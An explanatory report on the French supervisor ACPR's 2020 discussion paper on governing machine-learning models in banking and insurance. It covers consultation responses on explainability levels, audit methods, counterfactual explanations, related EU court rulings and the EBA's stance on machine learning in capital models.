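# The ACPR's 2020 paper on AI governance in finance: consultation responses and influence on EU rules

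## What did the ACPR put to consultation in 2020, and who answered?

The Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution (ACPR) is the French supervisor of banks and insurers. In June 2020, Laurent Dupont, Olivier Fliche and Su Yang of its Fintech-Innovation Hub, which studies new technology in the two industries, published *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, a discussion paper on machine learning. In this branch of AI, a program derives a predictive model from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. The paper, which imposed no obligations, set out how a bank or an insurer might design, explain, monitor and audit such models, and asked for comment.

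Fliche was head of the Hub and Dupont a data scientist at the ACPR, according to the Institut Louis Bachelier, a French research institute that organised a workshop on the paper. Dupont was later the sole named author of both official accounts of the 26 written replies. Both are titled *Gouvernance des algorithmes d'intelligence artificielle dans le secteur financier* and dated December 2020. One is a five-page summary, and the other is a 26-page analysis that goes through the questionnaire question by question.

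### The 2018 report and its consultation

The ACPR had begun its work on AI in early 2018 with a task force. Its members included banks, insurers, fintech companies and their trade federations, as well as public bodies such as the data-protection authority (CNIL) and Tracfin, the finance ministry's anti-money-laundering service. *Intelligence artificielle* (Fliche and Yang, 2018) drew on the task force's discussions to give a first survey of the uses and risks of AI in French finance. Firms already used learning algorithms widely to process documents and detect fraud. They hardly used them where the effect on customers was strong, as in credit scoring, which estimates how likely a borrower is to repay, and Fliche and Yang expected no such use before 2020.

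Fliche and Yang called for short-term practical work on the minimum a firm must do to keep control of its algorithms. That meant finding ways to prove an algorithm's reliability so that internal and external auditors can check it, making its results explainable, and studying how employees and customers behave when an algorithm is part of the process. Some members of the task force wanted a code of conduct, while others thought it was too early for one because the industry had so little experience. Fliche and Yang acknowledged that early norms could block useful applications, but they did not think work on governance should wait.

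The consultation on this report had 19 open questions. It drew 36 written replies, five of them in English, and the Hub also spoke with more than twenty firms and researchers. The results came out in mid-2019. A year later, Dupont and colleagues cited the exercise as evidence that financial firms were "particularly eager for regulatory guidance". The replies were less enthusiastic than that. According to *Intelligence artificielle* (2019), the ACPR's analysis of the responses, most respondents opposed new regulation and wanted the supervisor to work within the existing rules. They were open to recommendations, in the ordinary sense of the word, and to clarification of existing texts. But when the ACPR asked which areas most needed such guidance, few respondents gave a precise answer, which it found a little surprising. No one tried to define explainability, although one question had asked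 for a definition.

### The workshops

Before those results appeared, the Hub had begun work on concrete cases. It called for volunteers in March 2019, and the workshops ran until May 2020. Participants presented an algorithm and the problems of governing it. In the main workshops, data scientists from the firm and the ACPR then reviewed the source code and models together. The ACPR had promised that the workshops had no link to its supervisory procedures, and Dupont and colleagues state that their descriptions are not an evaluation of the algorithms. The figures below are therefore best read as what the participants reported.

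Two banking groups took part in the work on money laundering. One had trained a neural network to sort alerts about payments that might involve people on sanctions lists, and to send the most sensitive alerts directly to senior analysts. The first-level team's workload fell by about 10%. The other group ran a model alongside its rule-based software to catch suspicious transactions that the rules missed, and the share of alerts that led to a report to the authorities doubled.

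On customer protection, an insurer showed a model that prefilled home insurance quotes by predicting, for instance, whether the customer lived in a house or a flat. It was right about 90% of the time on the three main variables. The harder problem was that customers might accept a wrong entry without noticing. At first, the system ticked the cover for valuables in every quote, and 60% of customers unticked it. The insurer then used the model's prediction to decide whether to tick it.

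The remaining topic was meant to be internal models, the risk models that a bank or insurer uses, with the supervisor's approval, to calculate the capital it must hold. The volunteers proposed something slightly different, and the topic became credit. The two subjects are related because a bank can use credit scores to sort its loans into risk classes and then compute capital requirements from those classes. Still, most of what the ACPR learned about capital models from the workshops was indirect.

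#### A banking group's scoring models

A banking group gave the ACPR access to three credit-scoring models, for company loans, used-vehicle loans and household-equipment loans. Dupont and colleagues describe the household-equipment model most fully. The bank wanted to decide each application within five minutes and rely less on scores from outside credit bureaus, so it added its own data on customers' behaviour. Its data scientists compared several methods and chose gradient tree boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Fixed rules, such as those on age and over-indebtedness, are applied before the score and carry more weight, and an employee can override the result in either direction.

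The Gini score, which measures how well a model separates borrowers who default from those who repay, was only a few percentage points higher here than with the traditional model. For other models that had started out weak, it rose by up to 23 points. Even a small rise generally means a significant fall in expected credit losses, according to the paper.

In this banking group, the credit team gives a separate validation team the documentation and all the source code. The validators review the documented design, then re-run the training and testing to see whether they get the same results. If a score also feeds a capital model, they present it to the group's risk committee, and the file goes on to the European Central Bank where necessary. Validators must be able to evaluate a machine-learning model, but some of the group's local entities lacked enough data scientists even to build one. The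 new scoring models were still running in parallel with the old ones and were not yet in production, so the teams could not yet say how stable the new models would be or how often they would need updating.

#### A consulting firm's hybrid models

The other participant was a large consulting firm that offers banks a platform for estimating the probability of default on existing loans. The firm decided early on not to deploy machine learning directly. The platform first builds a logistic regression, the classical method for such estimates. It then trains several hundred more complex models, picks the best, and looks for groups of borrowers for whom the regression is inaccurate. In the case studied, 20% of the population accounted for 80% of the error. A risk expert turns the difference between the two models into a limited number of business rules, which are added to the regression to form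 the final model. The reported gain in Gini score was typically around 5%.

Such a model fits the controls that banks already have. The firm reviews the documentation and results with its client over several rounds. Back-testing after deployment follows the usual method of comparing predictions with actual defaults, with frequent checks on the groups to which the rules apply. The client's compliance and risk departments remain responsible for validating the model, and the client can return to the plain regression at any time. Early runs did not give reproducible results, but the firm later corrected this fault.

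Dupont and colleagues conclude from the two cases that machine learning makes initial validation more technical, that internal reviewers need monitoring tools, and that methods for explaining a model should be used in its routine oversight as well as in audits. These conclusions are plausible but rest on narrow evidence. The bank had not yet used its new scoring models in production, and the consulting firm was describing its own product.

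### What the 2020 paper kept and what it added

Much of the 2020 paper's agenda had already appeared in 2018. Fliche and Yang had narrowed AI down to machine learning and listed standard test data and drift-detection tools among the ways to check an algorithm's reliability. They had also warned that an employee takes on more responsibility by contradicting an algorithm than by agreeing with it, so human review may be weaker than it looks. All of these points return in the 2020 paper, which adds a four-level scale for the depth of an explanation and a plan for audits that combines inspection of code and documents with tests from outside. It has no counterpart to the 2018 chapter on how AI might concentrate or fragment the market.

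The other main addition was a set of four principles for designing and judging a model:

- **Appropriate data management** covers the data that go into the model and whatever the firm does to them before and after training. The firm should document all of it, so that others can check for breaches of data-protection law or of sector rules, and for discriminatory bias.
- **Performance** has a statistical side, how accurate the predictions are, and a business side. The choice of measure matters. Sales revenue, for example, is probably the wrong target for an algorithm that sells insurance, because the law requires the offer to fit the customer's needs.
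- **Stability** means that the model goes on behaving as it did when the firm approved it. The population may change, new cases may differ from the training data, and retraining may itself alter the results.
- **Explainability** means that people can understand why the model produced a result, or how it works in general, in as much depth as their role and the risk require.

In its 2020 paper, the ACPR found that the industry was at an early stage in dealing with bias. Firms examined fairness no further than they had with older methods, and tended to neglect the risk that a model reinforces bias already in the data. The ACPR returned to the subject in its *Document de réflexion « L'équité algorithmique dans le secteur financier »* (2026), with a questionnaire that asked for replies before 30 September 2026.

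Dupont and colleagues compare the four principles to the cardinal points of a compass and say that a firm usually cannot maximise all of them at once. The clearest conflict is between performance and explainability, since a more complex model may predict better but is harder to understand. In the credit workshops, the banking group accepted a complex model and added tools to explain it, whereas the consulting firm kept a simple model and carried over what it could from the complex ones. Retraining creates another conflict, because it lets a model keep up with new data, but the new version may treat the same applicant differently. The bank can then no longer reproduce or explain its earlier decision unless it has archived the old version.

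### Who answered

The paper came out on 11 June 2020 (Gide, 2020), less than four months after the European Commission's white paper on AI. "We expect a great deal from this consultation," said François Villeroy de Galhau, who chaired the ACPR as head of the French central bank, in the press release *Artificial intelligence* (ACPR, 2020). The ACPR's questionnaire (2020) had 23 questions, most of them in several parts. The ACPR asked firms to describe the algorithms they used, to judge the proposed explanation levels, and to say how they dealt with drift, bias, outsourcing and attacks on their models. One question was about the conditions under which machine learning might be used in capital models. The ACPR set the deadline at 4 September, but the trade association France FinTech gave it as 11 September.

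The ACPR received 26 written replies, ten fewer than for the 2018 report. They averaged 18 pages, and nearly all covered every question. About ten telephone interviews supplemented them. According to Dupont's analysis, the respondents were banks, technology suppliers, consultancies, trade associations and academic research institutes. Insurers are not on that list, but the replies described many uses of AI in insurance, which may have come from trade associations or banking groups with insurance arms. Consumer organisations are not listed either, so none of the listed groups mainly represents the people whom a credit model accepts or refuses.

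Dupont calls the number of replies relatively low and attributes it mainly to the breadth of the questionnaire, adding that the ACPR should have made clearer that partial answers were welcome. Some organisations did not reply because they had no objection to the principles, and some trade associations could not merge their members' contributions into a single reply. An association may have failed to do so because it lacked time or because its members disagreed, and in the second case the disagreement never reached the ACPR in writing.

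Answering was voluntary, and the respondents were probably ahead of the industry as a whole. Most had built up enough in-house expertise in machine learning for their needs, and almost all had run staff training on it. Their accounts of their own practice are therefore weak evidence about the average French bank or insurer.

Dupont names no respondents and seldom gives a count, usually writing "some", "several" or "most" without a breakdown by type. Readers therefore cannot tell whether several respondents who disliked a proposal were banks that would have had to comply with it or suppliers with a product to sell. Dupont was also reporting on the reception of proposals he had helped write. He opens his summary by stating that the replies support the paper's principles, and in the analysis he highlights the contributions he found most illuminating. But he also records a good deal of criticism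 in both documents, some of it aimed at ideas that the 2020 paper had promoted. He had little reason to invent objections to his own work, so the reported criticism deserves more confidence than the reported agreement. No respondent appears to have published its own reply, and without the originals nobody outside the ACPR can check his account of the criticism or the agreement.

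## How did respondents react to the four levels of explanation?

On explainability, the ACPR mainly wanted comments on a scale that grades explanations by depth. Dupont and colleagues defined four levels:

- Level 1 (observation) tells people what the algorithm does and what it is for. An information sheet may be enough.
- Level 2 (justification) gives the reasons for a result, either in general or in one case. It may be a simplified version of a deeper explanation, or a text that the model has learned to produce with its predictions.
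- Level 3 (approximation) describes how the algorithm works, often by inference from its behaviour. It requires special explanatory methods or an analysis of the model's structure and data.
- Level 4 (replication) is meant to prove that the algorithm works correctly. It requires a line-by-line review of the code and an examination of all the data and parameters.

The four levels classify explanations rather than models. A bank can explain the same decision tree at level 4 by setting out every branch, or at level 1 by stating that it is a decision tree and listing the data it uses. The aim at level 4 is to reproduce the model's behaviour exactly. Even this does not require understanding all the model's inner workings, which may be impossible with a deep neural network.

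The appropriate level depends mainly on the audience and on the risk of giving the task to a machine. A customer needs something intuitive, whereas an auditor needs technical accuracy, so one algorithm may call for several explanations. Dupont and colleagues suggested levels for four uses:

| Use of the model | Suggested level for each audience |
|---|---|
| Compensation offers on insurance claims | Customer 1, internal control 2, auditor 3 |
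| Prefilled insurance quotes | Customer 2, internal control or internal auditor 3 |
| Solvency calculations | Firm's governing bodies 2, validation team 4 |
| Alerts for freezing assets | Compliance analyst 1, internal control 2, auditor 3 |

The table has no row for a consumer who is refused a loan. This is surprising, because both participants in the workshops on internal models brought credit models, and the paper's example of a counterfactual explanation is a refused loan.

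### A loan refusal at each level

The figures in this example are invented. A customer applies for a loan of €12,000. A model made of several hundred decision trees estimates a 9% probability of default, and the bank refuses any application with a probability above 6%.

At level 1, the bank tells the customer that a statistical model estimates the risk of default from the application and the account history, and that the estimate was above the bank's limit. At level 2, it adds the reasons: the customer already repays €500 a month on other loans, which is a lot for her income, and she has been overdrawn three times in six months. It may also give a counterfactual explanation, for example that it would have granted the loan if her repayments had been €250 a month.

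At level 3, an auditor sees how much each factor contributes to the customer's estimated 9% probability of default. The average applicant's probability is 4%. This customer's repayments add 3 percentage points, her overdrafts 2.5 and her short time with the bank 0.5, while her permanent job subtracts 1. At level 4, a validation team reviews the code, data and parameters, rebuilds the model and gets 9% again for the same application.

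Nearly all respondents asked for examples of the four levels. One example they suggested was a loan refusal, with a notice for the customer and a separate explanation for data scientists.

### What respondents wanted to change

Respondents generally accepted the definitions and the two factors, according to Dupont's analysis. Most were content with four levels, though some preferred three. Respondents liked that the levels differ in kind and not just in quantity.

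Many respondents had trouble distinguishing levels 2 and 3, the two they considered most important. These levels overlap in the loan example, where the reasons the customer receives at level 2 are the largest figures from level 3, put into words. Some wondered whether level 2 was needed, or whether it should have a simple and a detailed version.

Some respondents considered level 4 unattainable in practice and closer to quality assurance than to explanation. They also feared it would lead to excessive demands, such as access to a supplier's code, without helping the people concerned understand anything. This is a fair point about customers, since a borrower learns nothing from hearing that a second team also got 9%. But Dupont and colleagues had reserved level 4 for the team that validates a solvency model, which does need to know whether the calculation is right.

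Respondents proposed few changes to the table, and most of these raised a level. One proposal was level 2 for insurance customers who are unhappy with an offer, because they will want to know the reasons for it. One respondent wanted level 2 or 3 as the default for all consumers. For compliance analysts who handle asset-freezing alerts, one respondent proposed level 3 so that they could learn when to trust the model and which variables to look at. Another wanted level 4 because of the risk of discrimination or a breach of the rules. Dupont and colleagues had chosen level 1 because they assumed the algorithm would not change how the analysts work. The case for a higher level is strong wherever that assumption is wrong.

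Several respondents pointed out that all the examples used tabular data. The examples left out chatbots and the automatic reading of customers' emails and documents, which are common in the industry. But respondents saw limited value in explaining language-processing models, which firms check by their results. Dupont replied that the ACPR would include such uses in future studies.

Some respondents made the more fundamental request that explanations be stable. Some methods rely on highly improbable data, or give radically different explanations for two nearly identical cases. These respondents wanted the required level of explanation to take this into account, and Dupont agreed. If a trivial change in an application produces different reasons, the bank cannot rely on those reasons, however detailed they are.

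### Which methods firms used

Respondents most often used methods that describe the data before training, such as exploratory analysis, together with some that explain a model after training. Among the methods applied after training, four were especially common:

- Partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes as one variable changes.
- LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case.
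- SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the variables, as in the level 3 figures above.
- A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates the complex one across all cases.

No respondent used methods that train a model to explain itself. Dupont notes in his summary that most of the explanation methods in use were experimental and very few had reached production. One trade association reported that its members mainly used them while building models, and usually chose LIME or SHAP. Several respondents doubted that LIME was reliable except on trivial models. Dupont and colleagues had already warned that an attacker can build a discriminatory model for which LIME and SHAP produce reassuring explanations.

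The replies also showed a conflict between accuracy and usefulness. A respondent from the insurance sector found that faithful technical explanations were rarely useful to staff or policyholders, and preferred explanations based on events in a customer's life. Another respondent warned that people are too easily persuaded by an explanation that makes a good story, even if it is less faithful to the model.

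In a talk a month before the results came out, Dupont treated explanation after training as a last resort. In his slides, *Explicabilité de l'IA en finance* (Dupont, 2020), he recommends that a firm first build a high-performing model and then look for an interpretable one that performs about as well. If it finds none, it should try a rival model or a hybrid before resorting to explaining the complex model. In every case, it should publish the performance of the best interpretable model, which would let outsiders see how much accuracy the complex model adds.

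### The dispute over counterfactual explanations

Dupont and colleagues had recommended counterfactual explanations above all for people affected by a decision. If the model gives result Y for an application X, the explanation is X′, the application closest to X for which the model would have given a different result. How closeness is measured is partly a choice, so a method can favour changes that the applicant is able to make, such as cutting monthly spending. It can also show a successful applicant how close she was to being refused.

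Many respondents knew little about the technique, and some of those who commented opposed it for loans. Lenders don't disclose the exact data behind a score, so that applicants cannot falsify what they declare or get round the rules. One example in the replies was a credit model whose strongest predictor was the number of small cash withdrawals in a recent period. Anyone who knew the threshold could adjust their withdrawals to improve their chances of getting credit, and the local regulator insisted on confidentiality.

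Respondents also doubted that customers would accept an explanation based on one or two variables, such as how long they had been with the bank. One preferred a general description of the algorithm, together with the customer's position in the range of scores. Another thought counterfactuals protected trade secrets, because a bank could explain a decision without revealing the whole model.

Both views on secrecy can be right. A single counterfactual discloses much less than the full formula, but it may disclose enough to let someone game the model if the variable is easy to manipulate. This risk is greater with cash withdrawals than with loan repayments that the bank can verify. Dupont reports no experiment comparing customers' acceptance of the two kinds of explanation.

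### Two court rulings

Two later judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) are relevant to the dispute. Both interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was already in force in 2020. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. When such a decision is made, Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

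*OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023) concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A consumer who had been refused credit because of his SCHUFA score asked how the agency had calculated it, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. The Court ruled that an agency makes an automated decision when it calculates such a score and lenders rely heavily on it, according to Boardman and Lölfing's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*. An agency therefore cannot avoid Article 22 merely because the lender makes the final decision. The same reasoning might apply to a bank whose employees nearly always follow its own score, although the case did not involve that situation.

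In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), the Court considered what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy, but the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her showed very good credit standing. The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough.

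The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have altered the result, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025). This is a counterfactual explanation, which the Court suggested but did not require. A company that invokes a trade secret must submit the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

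These rulings weaken the secrecy argument for decisions covered by the GDPR right, because a lender can no longer rely solely on its own non-disclosure policy. Giving a customer a general description of the algorithm and her position on a scale would probably not be enough either, unless the lender also told her which of her data it had used and how. The GDPR right is closest to level 2 of the ACPR's four levels. It is separate from the right to an explanation in the EU AI Act.

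### Bertrand's critique

In August 2020, Astrid Bertrand of Télécom Paris, a French engineering school, argued in *The ACPR's guidelines on explainability* (Télécom Paris, 2020) that the ACPR underestimated customers' needs. She praised the guidelines as the most detailed she had seen for financial services, but cited a Dutch case in which the court recognised a right to understand a model even when humans validate its recommendations.

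She wrote that consumers need only level 1 and that auditors would typically need level 4, which does not quite match the table. Dupont and colleagues suggested level 2 for a customer who receives a prefilled quote, level 3 for auditors, and level 4 only for the validation of a solvency model. Her objection still has force, because they gave insurance claimants only level 1 and left out borrowers who were refused loans.

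Bertrand also objected that the ACPR had not specified how firms should store the decision logs needed for explanations, even though storing them could be costly and conflict with the GDPR's rules on deleting data. Bertrand added that the ACPR had ignored the needs of other regulators, such as the data-protection authority, which may want to check for discrimination. Both points also appear in the replies, but this may not be independent support, because respondents cited a paper co-written by Winston Maxwell, who also published with Bertrand that year.

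Logs pose a practical problem because a bank cannot reproduce a decision once it has deleted the applicant's data, even if it has archived the old version of its model. It may also be unable to give the applicant the explanation she is entitled to under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

### The 2021 Tech Sprint

In June and July 2021, the ACPR held a hackathon, its first "Tech Sprint", to test explanation methods on realistic credit models. Four lenders, BPCE, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, Société Générale and Younited Crédit, took part (ACPR, 2021). They spent about six months preparing nine models with the ACPR and trained them on real customer data. The models used between 7 and 322 variables and ranged from combined logistic regressions to a neural network.

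Participants could send customer data to a model and receive a prediction, usually the probability of default, but they could not see the model or its training data. Professionals and students competed in separate sessions. Each team had a day to investigate and five minutes the next day to present its explanations to a jury of ACPR and Banque de France executives. No borrowers judged the results, so the event could not show whether customers would accept the explanations.

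The number of variables affected how hard a model was to explain more than the type of algorithm did, according to Dupont (2022), in *ACPR Tech Sprint on the explainability of artificial intelligence*. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were sometimes as hard to explain as more complex models. This is evidence against a proposal in the consultation to list the algorithms suited to each level of explanation.

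The organisers had also made two random forests differ by over-representing defaulters with no earlier banking incident in the training data for one of them. Such incidents therefore counted for less in that model, but detecting this proved too hard in the time available. Inferring the type of algorithm from outside was also extremely difficult. The teams could often tell which variables drove a prediction, but they learned little about how the lender had built the model. One respondent to the consultation had argued that explaining a model's design is at least as important as explaining the finished model, and the Tech Sprint results support this view.

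SHAP was the most prominent method, although it took a lot of computing time. Participants found that partial dependence plots can mislead, because they treat variables as independent and hide how rare some combinations of values are.

The teams disagreed about what to tell customers. Some wanted to include factors that a customer can change. Others pointed out that if age contributed to a refusal, the bank must disclose it even though the applicant cannot change it. Dupont classifies household income as a factor that customers cannot act on, but the 2020 paper's first example of a counterfactual explanation was a higher household income.

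Dupont reprinted the four levels unchanged. He wrote that the consultation had confirmed the paper's principles, and did not mention the objections to level 4 or to counterfactuals. But the French version of his report, *Tech Sprint sur l'explicabilité des algorithmes d'intelligence artificielle* (Dupont, 2022), has an annex that partly meets the request for illustrations. It gives sample explanations for a data scientist, a business expert, an auditor and a consumer, without assigning them to levels. For the consumer, it suggests counterfactual examples or a short explanation in plain language. The only sample written out in full is for a customer who gets a favourable decision because the loan would take over a home mortgage and the current account shows no rejected entries in the past three months.

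## How should machine-learning models be audited, and may they set bank capital?

Dupont and colleagues wanted an audit method that would serve both the supervisor and a firm's internal auditors, who periodically review the controls run by business units and compliance teams. Because auditors can't always read a model's code and sometimes have to test it from outside, the 2020 paper combines analytical evaluation, which examines the code, data and documentation, with empirical evaluation, which observes the model's outputs on chosen inputs.

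### The audit proposal

The auditor starts with the business process that the model serves and the explanation level that the firm has set for the model. At level 3 or 4, the stakes should be high, and the auditor examines the code and the trained model. At level 1 or 2, the auditor first checks that the low level suits the process's risks and legal requirements, and may then rely on testing the model from the outside. Without that check, a firm could avoid close inspection by giving its model a low level.

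Analytical evaluation depends on access to the code and its documentation. Firms that outsource a model should therefore secure that access for themselves and for the supervisor, according to Dupont and colleagues. For empirical evaluation, they proposed three techniques:

- **Explanation methods** that work on a trained model, such as SHAP, can be used without the code. Counterfactual explanations may also help to reveal unfair treatment or improper use of personal data.
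- **Benchmark datasets** are test data that the auditor prepares and runs through the model. They may be real and anonymised, synthetic, or a mixture of the two.
- **Challenger models** are rival models that the auditor builds in order to compare their predictions with those of the audited model.

Dupont and colleagues had doubts about the resources needed to build challenger models. They noted that a bank's credit model typically takes tens of employees several years to build, even though it covers only the bank's own data. The supervisor's inspectors analysed the existing model and checked it against the rules rather than building alternatives.

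Differences between firms' models add to the cost of auditing them. In the money-laundering workshops, some models rated a transaction as low, medium or high risk, while others gave a numerical score. The supervisor would have to adapt its datasets and challenger models to each firm's format. Dupont and colleagues suggested that the supervisor develop reusable software, collect data from public sources, regulatory reports and past inspections, and train its staff in data science. They also asked firms to keep their systems modular and well documented.

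They did not want every bank to use the same model, because a variety of risk models may protect the financial system against herd behaviour. A common benchmark also calls for caution, because models might become more alike if banks tuned them to the supervisor's test.

### Inspecting code and documents

Respondents had few objections to analytical evaluation. Dupont reports that many already had their own documentation formats, with similar contents despite the lack of a common standard. The documents covered the code and its versions, the training data, the modelling assumptions, the choice between candidate models, the decision threshold and the measured performance. Some firms also recorded the discussions with business staff that had led to a technical choice.

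One respondent argued that an external auditor needs everything required to rerun the model. This can be difficult if the model depends on a cloud service, because the supplier may change the software without notice and the bank may then be unable to reproduce an earlier decision. Computing power can also be an obstacle, since a model trained on very large datasets may need machines that the bank cannot spare from its daily operations.

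### The dispute over benchmark data

Several respondents accepted benchmark datasets for internal audit but objected to them in external audit. They doubted that synthetic data could measure performance meaningfully. They also thought it unfair to judge a bank's model on the supervisor's data, which might be more plentiful and go back further than the bank's own. A column in one dataset also may not mean the same as the matching column in another.

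Suppose a bank reports a Gini score of 60% on its own customers, but the supervisor runs 50,000 loans from other banks through the model and gets 48%. The bank may have overstated the model's performance, the other banks' borrowers may differ from its customers, or "income" may mean income before tax in one dataset and after tax in the other. The supervisor cannot tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

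These respondents preferred to test a model on the bank's own data, using borrowers or periods left out of the training. They thought the auditor should ask whether the bank had made the best use of its data. That is a fair way to judge the bank's modellers, but it is not enough to judge its solvency, because a model can be the best that the available data allow and still underestimate losses, for instance if the data contain no recession.

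The objection is also weaker when the auditor tests the model's behaviour instead of its accuracy. An auditor can submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's nationality, or halve an applicant's income, and see how the prediction changes. Synthetic data suit such tests well, although someone still has to put them into the format the model accepts.

### The dispute over challenger models

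Opinion on challenger models was more mixed, according to Dupont's summary. The main objection was that an auditor would often learn little from the comparison. A bank may spend months on its model, so an auditor who builds a rival more quickly, perhaps without the same data, will probably produce a worse one whether or not the bank's model is good.

Respondents also had practical objections to challenger models. They said there were no standard tools for running a model outside the environment where it was developed, and auditors would have to spend time explaining differences between the two sets of results. Internal auditors lacked the staff and equipment, and might also have to review every challenger, because the rules require periodic reviews of models. One respondent with experience of unstructured data thought challengers were feasible for tabular data but preferred benchmark datasets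 for text.

An auditor learns little if a hastily built challenger model does worse than the bank's model, but if the challenger does better despite its disadvantages, the bank needs to explain why. Respondents therefore had good reason to expect few useful results from challengers, but not to dismiss a case where the challenger does better.

They did not reject the technique when firms used it themselves, either. Dupont found that firms increasingly ran challengers alongside new models to track differences in performance over time. Some banks reported a similar practice in the consultation behind *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023), published by the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that works towards common rules for banks. They used, or planned to use, machine-learning challengers when validating their main capital model. A bank has the data and the time that an outside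 auditor lacks, so a supervisor might do better to inspect the bank's own challengers than to build new ones.

Some respondents preferred a method they called consistency analysis. The auditor decides in advance what results to expect, based partly on the regulations, and checks whether the model's results stay within an accepted margin. This is simpler than building a rival model, and its results are easier to use. But it can only detect faults the auditor has thought to look for, and the version Dupont describes still measures deviations from a reference model.

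One respondent asked whether the supervisor's own challenger model would have to be explainable. For example, if inspectors built a model to screen a bank's transactions and it flagged suspicious cases that the bank had missed, would the supervisor have to explain the model to prove that those cases were valid? Dupont recorded the question but did not answer it.

The 2020 paper's criteria suggest that how much a supervisor should explain its challenger model depends on how it uses the results. If inspectors treat the transactions the model flags only as leads and investigate each one by ordinary means, the evidence comes from the investigation and the model needs little explanation. If they cite the model's better detection rate as proof that the bank's controls are inadequate, the bank needs enough detail to contest the comparison.

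### Machine learning in capital models

Errors are especially serious in a model that determines how much capital a bank must hold. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank uses its own estimates of credit risk, such as the probability that a borrower will default. The EBA's *Discussion Paper on Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2021) distinguishes risk differentiation, in which the bank sorts borrowers into grades, from risk quantification, in which it gives each grade a probability of default based on long-run averages of yearly default rates.

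If 2%, 3%, 4%, 3% and 3% of the borrowers in one grade default in five successive years, the bank uses the average, 3%, in its capital calculation, subject to any adjustments. A machine-learning model might assign a borrower to that grade without being used to calculate the 3%.

Respondents to the ACPR disagreed, Dupont reports, about whether such a model should make predictions in a capital calculation at all. Those in favour set several conditions:

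- The bank defines clearly where it will use the model.
- It gives a detailed scientific justification for the choice of algorithm.
- The model predicts better than the one it replaces.
- Business staff can understand it, with the help of audit trails.
- The people responsible for the model can maintain it and keep it stable.

Others would allow only indirect use, in which machine learning finds new variables or business rules and the bank adds them to a traditional model. The consulting firm in the credit workshops had done this with its hybrid models. The auditor then has a simpler model to examine, but still needs to know how the bank found the rules, since even an easily read rule may reflect a chance pattern in the training data.

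One respondent saw a more basic conflict. Supervisors expect to be able to audit a capital model completely, but machine learning is appealing partly because developers make few assumptions and let the algorithm fit the model to the data. Another suggestion was to try machine learning in credit-risk models before extending it to other capital models.

### Model changes and model risk

There was more agreement about updates. A bank must have a policy defining which changes to a capital model it has to report to the supervisor. Dupont and colleagues argued that machine learning did not require a different policy. Banks already fit traditional models to data and adjust them when predictions diverge from outcomes, and some market-risk models update their parameters on a fixed schedule. The test in each case is whether the change is material.

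Respondents agreed with this view but wanted banks to run the old and new models in parallel before switching. Some added that a model that needs approval before use may have to be static, which would exclude models that keep learning in operation.

Some respondents thought the 2020 paper had neglected model risk management, the system a firm uses to identify, measure and control the harm that faulty models could cause. One respondent pointed out that using machine learning in a capital model affects every part of this system, from independent validation to the simulation of future losses. Another concluded that lighter initial validation was unrealistic, because independent reviews take time.

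This objection is a good one. Dupont and colleagues described validation in detail, but when discussing money laundering they called for shorter validation cycles without showing how these would fit with the reviews banks already require. However, respondents acknowledged that most model-risk systems don't account for the possibility, discussed in the 2020 paper, that employees may behave differently once an algorithm makes recommendations.

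### The European Banking Authority's position

The EBA published a broader study, the *EBA Report on Big Data and Advanced Analytics* (2020), in January 2020, five months before the ACPR's paper. Two-thirds of the banks surveyed already used such tools. They relied on their core banking data and avoided external sources, mostly because they doubted that external data was reliable and accurate, according to A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Publishes Report on Big Data and Advanced Analytics* (2020). The study's themes included explainability, data quality, fairness and auditability. The ACPR's paper has similar themes, but it came out too late to have influenced the study.

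In its 2021 discussion paper on capital models, the EBA found that banks used machine learning only to complement the standard model, for instance to prepare data, select variables or build challenger models. Some of the ACPR's respondents had favoured a similar indirect use. The EBA neither ruled out machine learning as the main model nor listed permitted algorithms, but a complex model has to meet the same legal requirements as a simple one.

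Some of those requirements are hard for machine-learning models to meet. Estimates must be plausible and intuitive and rest on at least five years of data, which newer data sources may not provide. The bank must also use its internal ratings in lending and risk management, to show that it trusts them for more than reducing its required capital. The EBA warned that this "use test" could discourage banks from adopting machine learning in lending, because the same model would then have to satisfy the capital rules.

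On explainability, the EBA recommended that banks measure how each variable affects the prediction, check that the effect makes economic sense, and summarise the model in plain terms for everyone who uses it. They should accept extra complexity only if it significantly improves the predictions. Validators should also examine the settings that developers choose before training, such as the depth of a decision tree. A tree with a depth of two can give at most four different predictions using three variables, but one with a depth of ten can give 1,024 using 1,023 variables.

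The EBA received 14 replies, eight of them from associations, and published its conclusions in August 2023. Machine learning was still at an early stage of use, and banks that used it or planned to did so mainly to sort borrowers by their probability of default. One published reply, *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, described a rating system for companies that included a machine-learning component and that supervisors had already approved.

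The replies may have understated the use of machine learning to value collateral. Only a few respondents reported it, but supervisors in several countries believed it was more common. The EBA also reports that 40% of respondents used Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, to explain their models. That cannot be a share of the 14 respondents, because 40% of 14 is 5.6. It is more likely a share of all the tools they mentioned.

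The EBA left its recommendations largely unchanged but said more about model changes. A bank must assess every update to the rating system it uses for capital. A significant change in the ranking of borrowers, or in their distribution across grades, is material and needs approval. The bank may not avoid approval by splitting one change into several small ones. But a challenger model may retrain itself freely as long as the rating system stays the same.

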